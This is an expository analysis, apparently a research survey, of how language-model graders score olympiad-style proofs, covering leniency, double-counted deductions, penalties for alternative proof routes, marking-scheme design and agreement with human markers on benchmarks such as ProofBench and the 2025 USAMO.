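Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader has 26% higher QWK and 14% less error than ProofGrader, the system that Ma and colleagues built from their ProofBench results. The QWK figure is the average gain across four models, ranging from zero for DeepSeek to 39% for Qwen. However, the ProofGrader in this comparison is only a prompt, run 16 times on these four models, and its wording matches the strict version. Ma and colleagues' own system uses o3, the advisory prompt and five runs, so the comparison doesn't show that MABGrader would beat it.

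Training a grader on flawed proofs can also reduce leniency. Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the machine-made set, leaving out the 2025 USAMO, then tested it on that contest with both documents. Its bias fell from +3.23 to +0.17, so it was no longer lenient, but it still graded poorly, with QWK rising only from 0.02 to 0.23. Training also helped on ProofBench, where the bias fell from +1.11 to +0.15 and QWK rose from 0.70 to 0.79.

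### Limits of planted errors

Forty-eight proofs are too few to distinguish between graders with similar results. They also cover only six problems, and proofs of the same problem share a marking scheme, so one awkwardly worded checkpoint can affect the marks of several proofs.

The marking scheme also determines what counts as the right mark. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which describes how human markers assessed models on the USAMO, notes that the contest doesn't release official schemes, so the evaluators had to write their own. In Problem 1, another writer might well have decided that $n^k < (2n)^k$ was too obvious to be worth a point. A grader without the scheme could understand the proof perfectly, give it 7, and be counted as one point too lenient. Not having the scheme wouldn't justify giving the cupcake proof 5 or 6, since it's hard to imagine a sensible scheme that would award either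 mark.

Finally, every proof in the set follows the reference solution until an error appears. The graders never had to mark a correct proof that took another route, so these tests can't show whether a reference solution or marking scheme would lead them to take points off such a proof.

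## What misgraded proofs show about partial credit

A grader can give a flawed proof too many points because it misses the flaw, or because it finds the flaw and deducts too little. The first is a mathematical error and the second is a scoring error, which can also make a mark too low if the grader deducts too much. The difference matters when improving a marking scheme, because the scheme sets the deductions but the grader has to check whether each step is true. Bias and MAE don't separate the two errors, so someone has to read the proofs alongside the grader's written assessments to tell them apart.

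Ma and colleagues did this for ProofGrader, the best system in their study. ProofGrader runs o3 five times with the reference solution, the marking scheme and the advisory prompt, then takes the median mark.

### Which proofs ProofGrader misgrades

ProofGrader's marks were more than one point too high on 10.8% of proofs and more than one point too low on 12.2%. These must be percentages of the whole ProofBench set, since they correspond to 47 and 53 of its 435 proofs. The average bias is almost exactly zero, even though the marks on these 100 proofs were off by more than one point.

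ProofGrader misgraded 28.9% of o3's proofs, 23.3% of Gemini's and 16.9% of DeepSeek-R1's. Ma and colleagues read this as a sign of bias, because ProofGrader is built on o3. If so, the bias is against o3's own proofs, which it marked too low on average. The error rates also rise with the quality of the proofs. The experts gave o3's an average of about 2.9, Gemini's 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1's 1.8, and worthless proofs are easier to mark than half-finished ones.

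For the close reading, Ma and colleagues chose 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were two or more points away from the expert mark. ProofGrader's final mark, the median of the five runs, may still have been right on some of these. For example, if the expert mark was 3 and the runs produced 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, the median would be 3.

The analysis of ProofGrader's errors covers three ways in which marks came out too high and three in which they came out too low, with one case of each and no count of how often each occurred. It doesn't compare these proofs with ones that ProofGrader marked well, which probably share many of the same features. For example, nearly all model-written proofs look polished, including the correct ones. The analysis also treats the expert mark as right, although the experts sometimes disagreed by two points or more. The cases therefore show how a mark can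 go wrong, but not which cause is the most common.

### Too many points for a flawed proof

o3's proof of Problem 2 from the 2025 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad (APMO) contains several correct manipulations, but it rewrites a key condition incorrectly and wrongly concludes that a whole range of pairs (a, b) always satisfies the problem's constraint. ProofGrader tended to give high marks to proofs like this, whose sections, lemmas and final condition closely match the marking scheme. In doing so it misjudged the mathematics, and the scheme may have contributed to the error by supplying a list of features to look for.

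Luong and colleagues print a similar failure by their IMO-ProofBench grader, in enough detail to check. The problem is to show that

$$x^2+y^2+z^2+t^2 \ge xyzt$$

for positive numbers with $2(x+y+z+t) \ge xyzt$. The proof correctly notes that $x+y+z+t \ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean. It then "substitutes" this into the given condition to get

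$$8\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \ge xyzt.$$

But $2(x+y+z+t)$ is at least as large as each side of this new inequality, so we can't tell which side is larger. With $x=y=z=1$ and $t=81$, the given condition holds (168 is more than 81), but the new inequality fails, because 24 is less than 81.

The false step removes the whole difficulty, because it would mean that $xyzt$ is at most 16, and the result would then follow in a line or two. The human marker gave the proof 0. The grader had a reference solution and grading guidelines, but its assessment repeated the substitution as if it were valid.

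A grader sometimes locates an error but misjudges how serious it is. DeepSeek-R1's proof of Problem 3 from the 2024 APMO reduces the problem to the claim that a function $f(s,t)$ is never negative. Counterexamples show that it can be negative, so the reduction fails. ProofGrader often treated errors like this as missing justification and gave partial credit.

Suppose a proof uses $x^2+y^2 \ge 2xy$ without justification. One line can fill this gap, since $(x-y)^2$ is never negative. A proof that uses $x^2+y^2 \ge 3xy$ can't be repaired that way, because the claim fails at $x=y=1$. A small deduction is fair for the first proof but far too small for the second. A grader who confuses the two has failed to check whether the claim is true. The Trojan-Bench proof that Gemini marked 7 sixteen times may be a similar case, since one attempt's output described a real error as a mere transcription slip.

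The last over-marked case is Gemini's proof of Problem 5 from the 2023 APMO, an elaborate argument based on a height function. It works only if certain paths never cross and the ordering it constructs is consistent, and Gemini checked neither. ProofGrader rewarded the overall structure and the technical vocabulary. A marking scheme could make credit for the ordering depend on proving both conditions, but its writer would have to foresee the use of a height function.

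### Too few points for a good proof

Language models often abandon a failed attempt at a proof and start again. DeepSeek-R1's solution to Problem 2 of the 2023 APMO begins with incorrect equations about divisors and a claim that larger values of $k$ give no solution. It then restarts and finds all the solutions with a valid argument. A human marker grades the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt, which can reduce a fully correct proof's score to nearly zero.

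This is an error in how many points to deduct, because the early mistakes are real but should not lower the mark. The IMO-ProofBench prompt explicitly rules out deductions for discarded work, and ProofGrader's prompt has no such rule. The nearest rule is in the prompt that Ma and colleagues used to write their schemes. Under that rule, the grader marks the best of several distinct proofs, with a suggested cap of 5 if the proofs contain contradictory claims. An abandoned attempt will often contradict its replacement, so the cap could lower a correct proof's mark by 2 points, but it can't explain a mark near zero.

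ProofGrader can also require too much detail. In Problem 1 of the 2023 USAMO, o3 used a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled a point. A person would probably correct the label mentally and read on, but ProofGrader treated every later statement about angles and collinear points as unjustified. The instructions for writing the schemes rule out deductions for slips in notation "unless they break validity". On a literal reading, a wrong label does break validity, because everything after it refers to the wrong point. A clearer rule would be to ignore a slip if the obvious correction leaves a valid proof.

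Luong and colleagues give a harder case, in which a geometry proof received 6 from the human marker and 0 from the grader. The proof depends on a lemma about three fixed lines through a point $C$ and a circle through $C$ that meets them again at $X$, $P$ and $Q$. The lemma claims that the angle between $XC$ and the tangent at $X$ is the same for every such circle. This is false in general but true if the segment $PQ$ always has the same direction, because changing the circle then only scales the figure from $C$ without changing its angles. The human marker considered this an easy repair to an otherwise complete proof.

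The grader was right that the lemma was false and that the rest of the proof depended on it, but it deducted too many points. The scale contributed heavily to this mistake, because the grader could give only 7, 6, 1 or 0. The guidelines determine what earns 1 point, and this solution was entirely different from anything in them, so once the grader had decided that the flaw was serious, 0 was almost the only mark it could give. A human marker who thought 6 was too generous could have given 4 or 5.

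In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues found graders taking points off for correct mathematics. One problem asks for a proof of an "if and only if" statement about minimum spanning trees, which are the cheapest ways to connect all the points of a network. One direction of the statement is false, so a good answer gives a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer 0.75 out of 1 because the answer didn't prove the false direction. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave one 0.9, though it wrote that the student's insight was better than the flawed problem. Graders in the study also rewarded invented proofs of false statements. A rubric line giving full credit for a counterexample would probably prevent the deductions, if the rubric's writer knows the statement is false.

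### One flaw charged twice

Ma and colleagues' remaining example is DeepSeek-R1's solution to Problem B4 of the 2022 Putnam. The solution analyses several cases correctly but ends with a wrong expression that contradicts its earlier reasoning. On proofs like this, ProofGrader withheld credit for the checkpoints the error affected and also deducted points for a major error, which can bring a proof with substantial progress down to 0.

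A deduction for an error can cancel the credit for correct work. Suppose a marking scheme awards 2 points for reducing a problem to two cases, 3 for settling the harder case, and 2 for finishing from there, but subtracts 2 for a false claim in the main argument. A contestant does the reduction correctly, then makes a false claim in the harder case and builds the ending on it. The reduction earns 2 points and the other two checkpoints earn nothing. The deduction then lowers the mark from 2 to 0.

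A cap works better than a subtraction here. If a flaw costs $L$ points in checkpoints and the rest of the proof is perfect, then subtracting a further $d$ points makes the total cost $L+d$ (up to the full 7). Capping the mark at $c$ makes the total cost

$$\max(L,\ 7-c).$$

In other words, a subtraction adds the two charges together, while a cap applies only the larger one.

A cap also limits the opposite mistake, which is to give credit for later steps that an early error has made meaningless. In the flawed proofs that Ospanov and colleagues built, a gap in a fundamental step typically costs points on other criteria too. Suppose a grader sees the false claim but doesn't follow it through, and gives the invented proof 2 points for each of the three checkpoints:

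| Penalty for the false claim | Grader withholds the later checkpoints | Grader credits the later steps anyway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| Subtract 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Cap at 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the cap, the mark no longer depends on how the grader treats the later steps. But the cap only helps if the grader recognises that the claim is false.

The real ProofBench scheme for the 2025 USAMO polynomial problem could also lead a grader to penalize the same gap twice. It subtracts 1 point from a proof that never uses the fact that $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ, so an otherwise perfect proof should get 6. But the two zero coefficients don't follow without that fact, so a grader could reasonably withhold the 2 points for deducing them, and subtracting the extra point as well would leave 4.

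ProofBench's rules don't stop a grader from taking off points for the same flaw twice, once at a checkpoint and again through a deduction. Only the largest deduction can apply, which prevents two deductions for the same flaw but not this overlap. The advisory prompt's warning against double-counting is about giving credit twice. Ma and colleagues could add a sentence forbidding the overlap, though they haven't tested whether o3 would follow it.

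### Why geometry marks are unstable

Ma and colleagues describe geometry as particularly brittle because its proofs are often long chains. A proof might show that two triangles are similar, use that to find a ratio of lengths, and use the ratio to show that three lines meet at a point. If the first step fails, everything after it fails too. In a proof that treats separate cases, an error in one case may leave the others intact.

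A grader's judgement of a single step can decide most of the mark. ProofGrader sometimes accepted an invalid step, such as one that relied on a transformation turning circles into circles when it doesn't. At other times, it treated the rest of a proof as unproved because a routine equality of angles was left unstated. Suppose a grader accepts a disputed first step on half its runs, giving 7 when it does and 1 when it doesn't. The average mark is 4, which is wrong whether or not the step is valid. The median of five runs is 7 or 1, depending on chance.

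The failure counts are weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues report that algebra and geometry each account for about 25% of failures, more than any other area. Olympiad problems usually fall into four areas, so a share of about a quarter isn't surprising. Ma and colleagues also don't say how many of the 145 problems are geometry.

Human markers also find some of these proofs hard to check. Many models answered the two geometry problems of the 2026 USAMO with pages of algebra. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena team assumed that its three graders had together found every flaw in these proofs, and concentrated on deducting points for those flaws consistently. This is a sensible way to correct the size of deductions, but the human marks would not account for any flaw that all three graders missed.

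### Finding flaws before pricing them

If graders make two kinds of error, an obvious idea is to split the job. Ma and colleagues tested a grader that first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its key errors, then uses that list to choose a mark. Both versions in this table had the reference solution and the marking scheme, and each cell gives MAE, then bias:

| Grader | One step | Two steps |
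|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 / −0.01 | 1.07 / −0.10 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 / +0.76 | 1.25 / +0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 / +0.73 | 1.30 / +0.53 |

The two-step version lowered all three graders' marks, which helped the two that had been too generous and hurt o3, much as the strict wording did. It doesn't seem to have made the graders better at telling proofs apart, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 ranked proofs worse with two steps and o4-mini ranked them only slightly better. This may be because mistakes in the first step's list carry over to the second step. The grader may never deduct points for a false claim that the list omits, and it may well deduct them for a listed error that came from an abandoned attempt.

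The MathArena results suggest that better schemes alone won't be enough. For the 2026 USAMO, three graders used the same hand-revised schemes. After human review, Claude Opus 4.6's proofs had earned 47.0% of the available points. GPT-5.4 had given them the same score, but Claude itself had given them 58.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had given them 66.1%, an average of 1.3 points too many per proof. A faulty scheme can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.4 used the same one, though unclear phrasing could have caused one model to misgrade and not another. Without individual cases, it isn't possible to tell how often Gemini missed a flaw and how often it deducted too few points for one.

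The team's remedy was to take the lowest of the three marks. If the marks were too far apart, each grader first saw all three assessments and marked the proof again. Taking the lowest mark helps catch flaws, because only one grader has to find them, but it also lets one grader unfairly lower the final mark by penalising an abandoned attempt or deducting marks twice for the same error. This doesn't seem to have lowered marks much on the 2026 USAMO, where the combined marks for Gemini's and Claude's proofs were each only 0.6 percentage points below the marks after human review. However, the reviewers could see the graders' explanations, which may have brought the two sets of marks closer together.

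## Correct proofs that take a different route

A correct proof deserves full marks whatever method it uses. But people and models usually write a marking scheme from one or two known solutions, so the grader may check a proof for steps it doesn't need. Most grading prompts allow other methods, but the grader may still reject them.

A brief search found no study that sorts correct proofs by route and reports the marks for each group. Ma and colleagues told their human markers to credit valid alternatives, but they don't say which ProofBench proofs were alternatives or how the graders treated them. The Trojan-Bench proofs of Ospanov and colleagues are damaged copies of the reference solution, so they don't test this either. The evidence below is therefore indirect, drawn from the wording of schemes and prompts and from experiments on physics and general-knowledge questions.

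### How a correct proof can lose marks

The most obvious danger is that a proof's steps match no checkpoint. This could happen with a model-written scheme that Qu and colleagues print for a counting problem. Path A runs from (0, 0) to (4, 4) and path B from (2, 0) to (6, 4), each moving one unit up or right at a time. The task is to count the pairs of paths that never meet.

The expected solution starts with all $70^2 = 4900$ pairs and subtracts those that meet. If two paths meet, swapping everything after their first meeting point gives one path from (0, 0) to (6, 4) and one from (2, 0) to (4, 4). There are $210 \times 15 = 3150$ pairs of that kind, and all of them must cross, so the answer is 1750. The checkpoints follow this argument:

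| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Find the total, 4900 | 1 |
| Use the swapping argument | 2 |
| Identify the swapped endpoints | 1 |
| Explain why every swapped pair must meet | 1 |
| Find the number to subtract, 3150 | 1 |
| Reach 1750 | 1 |

A slower solution needs no trick. Two paths can only meet at a point with the same value of $x+y$, so a contestant can compare them one diagonal at a time. On the diagonal $x+y=2$, path B is at (2, 0), and path A can be at (0, 2) in one way or at (1, 1) in two ways. The contestant can keep these counts in a table and update it for each new diagonal, discarding any pair that has met. By $x+y=8$, path A has reached (4, 4), and the table has 560 ways for B to be at (5, 3) and 630 ways for B to be at (6, 2). B can finish in two ways from (5, 3) and one way from (6, 2), so the total is $2 \times 560 + 630 = 1750$.

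This solution is complete, but the numbers 4900 and 3150 never appear in it. A grader that applied the checkpoints literally would give it 1 point out of 7, for the final answer. The scheme also gives no credit for summing over grid points "without a valid summation method", and a careless grader might mistake the table for such a sum.

Some prompts encourage this sort of marking. Qu and colleagues print one that describes the scheme as the steps of a correct proof, adds that "any model should follow these steps", and instructs the grader to follow the scheme exactly.

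A proof that contradicts a correct reference solution contains an error, but a proof can also lose marks for a harmless difference that a grader mistakes for a contradiction. In the USAMO problem about digits in base $2n$, the reference solution chooses $N = 2^{k-1}(d+1)$. Any larger $N$ also works, so a proof can choose $2^k(d+1)$ instead. The RefGrader prompt of Mahdavi and colleagues lists "different numerical values for the same quantity" as a kind of contradiction, and a grader that compared the two values without checking what $N$ is used for could mark the larger one wrong.

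Sometimes a proof lacks only a phrase that the scheme requires. Another scheme from Qu and colleagues covers a proof that a certain sequence of whole numbers eventually repeats. It caps the mark at 5 if the contestant shows that the sequence is bounded but doesn't explicitly mention the pigeonhole principle or the finite number of states. A contestant who writes "a bounded sequence of positive integers must take some value twice" has made the same deduction without using either phrase.

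A grading scheme may also omit a useful partial result that an incomplete proof establishes. The experts who reviewed the ProofBench schemes complained about this and gave Problem 1 of USEMO 2024 as their example. The model-written schemes divided partial credit among the steps of the official solution, whereas Evan Chen's official scheme awarded it according to the strength of the bound a contestant had justified.

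Suppose a problem asks for a proof that a process stops within 100 moves, and the official solution combines two lemmas. One contestant proves by another method that it stops within 150 moves. A second proves the first lemma but no bound. A scheme that awards points for steps in the official solution might give the first contestant 0 and the second 2, while a scheme that awards points for the bound proved might do the reverse.

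Ma and colleagues report that experts attributed this to the model's inability to anticipate other strategies without examples. The experts suggested schemes that divide the points for a bound among its steps but also name a weaker bound that earns partial credit. The scheme-writing prompt that Ma and colleagues print doesn't include this suggestion. Following it would help, but only with weaker bounds that the scheme's writer thought of.

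### Graders with a wrong or incomplete reference

Giving a grader a wrong reference solution should make it easy to tell whether it relies on the reference too much. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, using 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, most of them worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. Five newer models then marked the same answers with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a deliberately wrong one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five graders, made the wrong solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten.

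The human markers had given full marks to 652 of the answers. When the five graders had no reference solution or the correct one, their average errors on these answers ranged from about 4% to 12% of the available marks. With the wrong one, the errors ranged from about 29% to 60%. All of this error came from marking too low, and many correct answers got close to zero. On five questions worth several marks each, all five graders gave 0 to an answer that deserved full marks, even though its working was clear.

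Giving the graders the correct solution also had a small drawback. It cut the number of worthless answers that all five graders gave full marks from 13 to 2. But the number of fully correct answers that all five gave 0 rose from 9 to 12, although the prompt told them to credit a clearly correct alternative method. The correct answers marked too harshly included some with rough estimates, unusual phrasing or different rounding, such as one that gave 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4.

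Three extra cases out of 652 is a tiny increase, and the solution may not have caused it. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied a solution, they also told the graders to be strict about what earns credit. The comparison between correct and wrong solutions doesn't have this problem, because the instructions stayed the same.

A wrong number in a physics reference solution is not much like a different route in a proof. The altered solutions contradicted the correct answers, whereas two correct proofs of the same theorem never contradict each other. A proof problem also usually states the conclusion, so a grader can't fail a proof just because its last line doesn't match the reference. The physics prompt asked only for a mark, and a grader that writes out its checks might notice that the reference is wrong. But the experiment does show that current models will often mark down correct work to agree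 with a reference, which would hurt an alternative proof.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested 13 models as judges of answers to factual questions, and replaced some of the reference answers with wrong ones. The judges were supposed to treat the supplied reference as correct even when it was wrong, but many didn't. Swapping references at random on a set of science questions cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop disappeared when the new reference matched the answer the judge would have given itself. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning prompts didn't solve the problem.

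If graders of proofs behaved this way, they would credit any argument they recognised as valid, whatever the reference contained, so alternative proofs would be fairly safe. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The judges did worst when a false answer matched the false reference, often rejecting the answer. They followed the reference more reliably when it conflicted with a true answer, which is the case the physics study tested.

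GPT-5, the most capable judge, also followed the reference nearly all the time, with an accuracy of at least 95% on every data set when references were swapped. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering scored 85.2% on the science questions with random swaps, compared with 49.3% for the version that doesn't. The tendency to ignore references may therefore be found mostly in older or quicker models, and it would be unwise to rely on it to protect a correct proof that differs from the reference.

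Both experiments used false references, but the usual problem in proof grading is a reference that is correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) provides evidence on this from factual questions with lists of acceptable answers. A judge that compared 624 answers with these lists was too strict on 66 and too lenient on only 5. Incomplete lists caused most of the strict errors.

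They then built a grader that accepts answers that match the list and otherwise consults evidence retrieved for the question. On new answers, the list-based judge withheld about 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved, and the new grader withheld 8%. However, the credit given to wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%.

This is closer to the case of an alternative proof, since a reference solution lists only one of the possible proofs. But most factual questions have only one right answer, so a judge is usually right to reject an answer that isn't on the list. A different method is much weaker evidence that a proof is wrong. The 66-to-5 ratio therefore probably overstates the imbalance for proofs, particularly as graders of proofs are usually too lenient.

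The approach of Feng and colleagues suggests a sensible rule for proofs, which is that a match with the reference is good evidence that a step is right, but a mismatch is a reason to check the step rather than deduct points. Checking is the hard part, because a grader usually can't look up a contestant's new lemma the way a fact-checker can look up who won a race.

### Why average scores can hide the penalty

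A grader could fail every alternative proof and still have good overall scores, because such proofs may be rare. Suppose that 25 of 100 proofs deserve 7 and the other 75 deserve 0. Five of the 25 correct proofs take an unexpected route, and the grader gives each of them 3. It marks everything else perfectly. The mean absolute error is then

$$\frac{5 \times (7-3)}{100} = 0.20.$$

With a pass mark of 6, the full results are:

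| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| MAE | 0.20 |
| Bias | −0.20 |
| QWK | 0.95 |
| Pass/fail agreement | 95% |
| Correct proofs that pass | 80% |
| Correct alternative proofs that pass | 0% |

Anyone looking at the first four rows would think this grader was excellent, far better than any real one. Only the fifth row suggests a problem, and a reader would probably just assume the grader is harsh in general.

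In a real grader, other errors would make the penalty even harder to see. If the grader marked the other 95 proofs about 0.21 points too high on average, the overall bias would be zero. A rise of 0.20 in the MAE is also not much larger than the uncertainty in typical results, since the 95% interval for o3 on ProofBench is about ±0.12. More proofs would narrow the interval, but neither more proofs nor repeated marking would reveal the cause unless someone labeled the proofs by route.

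The penalty could matter more in training than in testing. In a system like that of Qu and colleagues, the grader's marks are the reward, so a grader that gives 7 to the expected proof and 3 to an equally good alternative will steer the model away from the alternative. After enough training, the model may produce few alternative proofs.

### Schemes with more than one route

The simplest protection is to put the other routes in the scheme. The prompt that Ma and colleagues use for writing schemes asks for a separate chain of checkpoints for each legitimate approach. The grader must mark one chain only, choosing whichever gives the higher total. Steps that several approaches share go in a separate group, and the grader counts them once. Before deductions, the mark is

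$$S + \max(A, B),$$

where $S$ is the credit for shared steps and $A$ and $B$ are the totals for the two chains. A contestant with 1 shared point, 2 points on chain A and 3 on chain B gets 4, not 6.

One of the schemes that Qu and colleagues print has two chains and shows why the rule against adding their scores matters. The problem is to prove that four points in a triangle diagram lie on a circle. Three of them come from a given point $O$, and the fourth comes from another point $P$. Chain A gives 4 points for proving that $P$ is the isogonal conjugate of $O$, which means that at each corner of the triangle, the lines to $O$ and $P$ are mirror images in the angle bisector. It gives 3 more for deducing that the four points lie on a circle. Chain B, for contestants who work directly with angles, gives 4 points for establishing the angle properties of $P$ and 3 for the circle.

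The scheme describes the first part of chain B as "equivalent to deriving isogonality", so a contestant who does only that part earns 4 points on each chain. The correct mark is 4. But the printed scheme doesn't include the rule about marking one chain, and a grader that added the chains would get 8, capped at 7, and so give full marks to half a proof.

The two chains don't cover every approach either. A contestant could give the triangle coordinates, calculate the four points and check that they satisfy the equation of a circle, without mentioning an angle. A scheme writer can't list every possible proof, and a model given only the official solution has little basis for grading a different one. The USAMO polynomial scheme gives full credit for proving the final lemma by either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs, and the reference solution contains both proofs. A contestant who proves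 the lemma another way may lose credit if the grader treats those two methods as the only acceptable ones.

A catch-all checkpoint could cover complete proofs. Another version of the prompt from Ma and colleagues allows one worth up to 7 points, but only for a completely correct proof "that uses the same underlying idea". The table of path counts above wouldn't qualify. Dropping that condition would in principle cover every complete proof, but the grader would have to decide whether a proof is complete without help from the checkpoints, and graders tend to be too generous when they do that. Ma and colleagues don't compare schemes with and without extra chains or a catch-all, so the size of either effect is unknown.

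### Mapping steps to checkpoints

ProofBench's advisory prompt is more flexible. If a proof uses another valid method, the grader should match its steps to checkpoints with "the same logical role" and award the same points. The grader shouldn't deduct anything for a different order, different lemmas or a correct shortcut, unless the problem forbids them. It should apply a deduction only if the proof contains the flaw. Qu and colleagues print a ProofBench-style prompt that keeps this policy, including the instruction "do not auto-penalize" a proof for omitting a step its method doesn't need.

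Matching a proof to the marking scheme hardly matters when the proof is complete, because a grader that accepts the whole argument can give it 7. Matching an incomplete proof is much harder. Suppose a contestant sets up the table of path counts correctly but runs out of time halfway. The correct rule for updating the table is the main idea of the solution, so it might earn the 2 points for the swapping argument. The rule also ensures that no meeting goes unnoticed, which might earn the point for explaining why swapped pairs must meet. The attempt might instead deserve 5 points, since only arithmetic remains. The scheme doesn't settle which mark is right, and sensible human markers would disagree too.

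There is little evidence that the policy works. Strict wording lowered o3's marks on ProofBench, mostly by removing points that the proofs seem to have deserved. We'd expect this if the advisory prompt had kept alternative proofs from losing marks, but the lost points could equally have come from proofs that followed the expected route. Ma and colleagues also print two very short prompts that differ mainly in whether they include the mapping instruction. Comparing them on alternative proofs would be a good test, but the published results include only one short prompt and don't separate the proofs by route.

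*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) uses a similar prompt to have a model compare two sets of feedback on a student's proof. The prompt includes an instruction to solve the problem independently and a note that the student's solution needn't match the reference. Solving the problem first could help a grader see the reference as one option among several, but it could also just lead the grader to favour two routes, its own and the reference's. In the physics study, a similar instruction didn't stop graders from giving 0 to correct answers that disagreed with a wrong solution.

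Human markers also get this instruction and have more freedom to act on it, but the QEDBench markers did not accept proofs that used an advanced theorem to skip the core of the exercise. That seems fair in a university course, where the point of an exercise may be to prove a special case of a famous theorem. As a result, though, a grader can't tell from "any route is fine" alone which shortcuts the human markers will accept.

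### Finding a reference that resembles the proof

RefGrader, a system by Mahdavi and colleagues, writes each scheme from the forum solution closest to the proof. This avoids some of these difficulties, because a popular problem can have forum solutions that use many different methods. Its model groups solutions only if they have the same main steps in the same order. If someone on the forum had solved the path problem with a table, a contestant who did the same would get a scheme for that method.

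The matching rule is rather crude. It counts how many main steps agree from the beginning, and uses later agreement only to break ties. Suppose a proof has the steps B, C, D, and two forum solutions have the steps A, B, C, D and B, X, Y. The first solution shares three steps with the proof, but the rule picks the second because its opening step matches. The model also has to choose a group even if none is similar, so a new proof still gets a scheme meant for a different approach.

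The reference solutions may also be wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues describe them as correct, but the prompt that groups them keeps any serious attempt, even a "potentially incorrect" one, and then chooses a representative for each group by brevity, originality and typesetting. The grader is later told that this solution is guaranteed to be correct and that it must flag anything that contradicts it. If the solution were wrong, a correct proof would face the same problem as the correct physics answers marked against a wrong solution.

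When a proof departs from the chosen solution, the grader follows four rules:

- The substitute step must provide the same kind of insight as the expected one and lead towards the same kind of conclusion.
- Everything that follows must still be valid.
- The substitute must not contradict key facts in the reference solution.
- The contestant must develop the substitute completely. An incomplete one gets no credit, "even if the core insight is correct".

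Under the last rule, credit for unfinished work depends heavily on its route. The plain version of RefGrader can give 1.5 points for three-quarters of a 2-point idea, but a contestant who gets equally far with a substitute idea gets 0. There is a reason to be this harsh, since language models are good at producing promising ideas that lead nowhere, and graders tend to reward them. But the rule gives 0 to both an empty substitute idea and three-quarters of a good one.

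The first rule could affect even complete proofs. The table solution has no step equivalent to swapping the ends of two paths, so under a literal reading of the rule, a grader using the swapping scheme should withhold the points for that step. RefGrader therefore depends heavily on finding a reference solution that uses the right method.

RefGrader performed much better overall than a grader with no reference, but this doesn't show whether the matching helped. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test a version with one fixed reference for every proof, or one given a deliberately dissimilar solution.

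Their groups of forum solutions would make a direct test fairly easy. For each problem with at least two groups, people could check that one proof from each is correct. The grader would then mark every proof twice, once with the reference and scheme from its own group and once with those from another. Because the proof would be the same both times, any consistent drop in marks with the other group's reference and scheme would be the penalty for taking a different route.

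## Agreement with human marks on benchmarks and in courses

People who use machine graders in their work supply whatever marking scheme or reference solution they have, then compare some of the marks with human ones. Because they rarely remove or alter these materials on purpose, such checks can't isolate the materials' effect, but they do show how accurately a grader that has them marks ordinary proofs.

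### The 2025 USAMO

*Proof or Bluff?*, one of the first checks of machine marking against human marking, found poor agreement. Eleven models attempted each of the six problems of the 2025 USAMO four times, and human markers scored the attempts. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 then marked the same work, each using the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a completed mark sheet. The table shows average totals out of 42. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals.

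| Marked by | Average total | Bias per proof | Correlation with human totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.6 | | |
| o4-mini | 9.4 | +0.8 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 | 17.5 | +2.2 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | 18.7 | +2.4 | 0.18 |

The best-known result is that machine graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. That was when o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points in total, while human graders gave them 0.9. The ratio is so large partly because the human score is so low, but the excess of about 3.1 points per proof is still a very large error.

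o3-mini was also nearly useless for ranking the models. It gave its highest total, 23.8, to QwQ, a model whose proofs had earned 1.2 points from the human markers.

The prompt may have contributed to the leniency. Its only worked example was the correct solution with full marks at every checkpoint, so it didn't show the graders how to withhold points, and nobody tested an example with a low mark.

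o4-mini came closest to the human marks but seemed to favour OpenAI's models. It marked the four OpenAI models 8.5 points out of 42 too high on average, and the other seven 2.8 points too high. Favouritism is one explanation, but *Proof or Bluff?* also describes the proofs by o3-mini and o1-pro as unusually clear and well organised. o4-mini overmarked those two models the most, by more than 10 points each. It may simply have been giving credit for neat presentation.

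The same explanation fits o3-mini's grading less well. The paper suggests that o3-mini gave QwQ high marks because QwQ's solutions were simple, and Flash-Thinking low marks because its solutions were chaotic, but elsewhere the paper calls both models' solutions chaotic.

### Why averages agree so well

Later in 2025, Luong and colleagues reported much better results for ProofAutoGrader, the four-mark grader they built for IMO-ProofBench and supplied with a reference solution and grading guidelines. They compared its marks with human marks for 14 public models on 60 problems. The correlation between the models' average marks from ProofAutoGrader and from humans was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

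These correlations say surprisingly little about individual marks. Suppose a grader adds the same amount of leniency to every mark, plus a random error with standard deviation $s$. If each model writes $n$ proofs, the correlation between human and grader averages is roughly

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + s^2/n}},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the models' human averages. The leniency isn't in the formula because adding a constant to every average doesn't change a correlation. The random error is there, but divided by the number of proofs.

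On the basic problems, the models' average marks from human graders ranged from 0.8 to 6.2 points out of 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so $V$ is about 2.7. Suppose the machine grader is very inaccurate on single proofs, with $s = 2.5$, so that its marks are typically about two points off. With 30 proofs per model, $s^2/n$ is 0.21, and the correlation is still 0.96.

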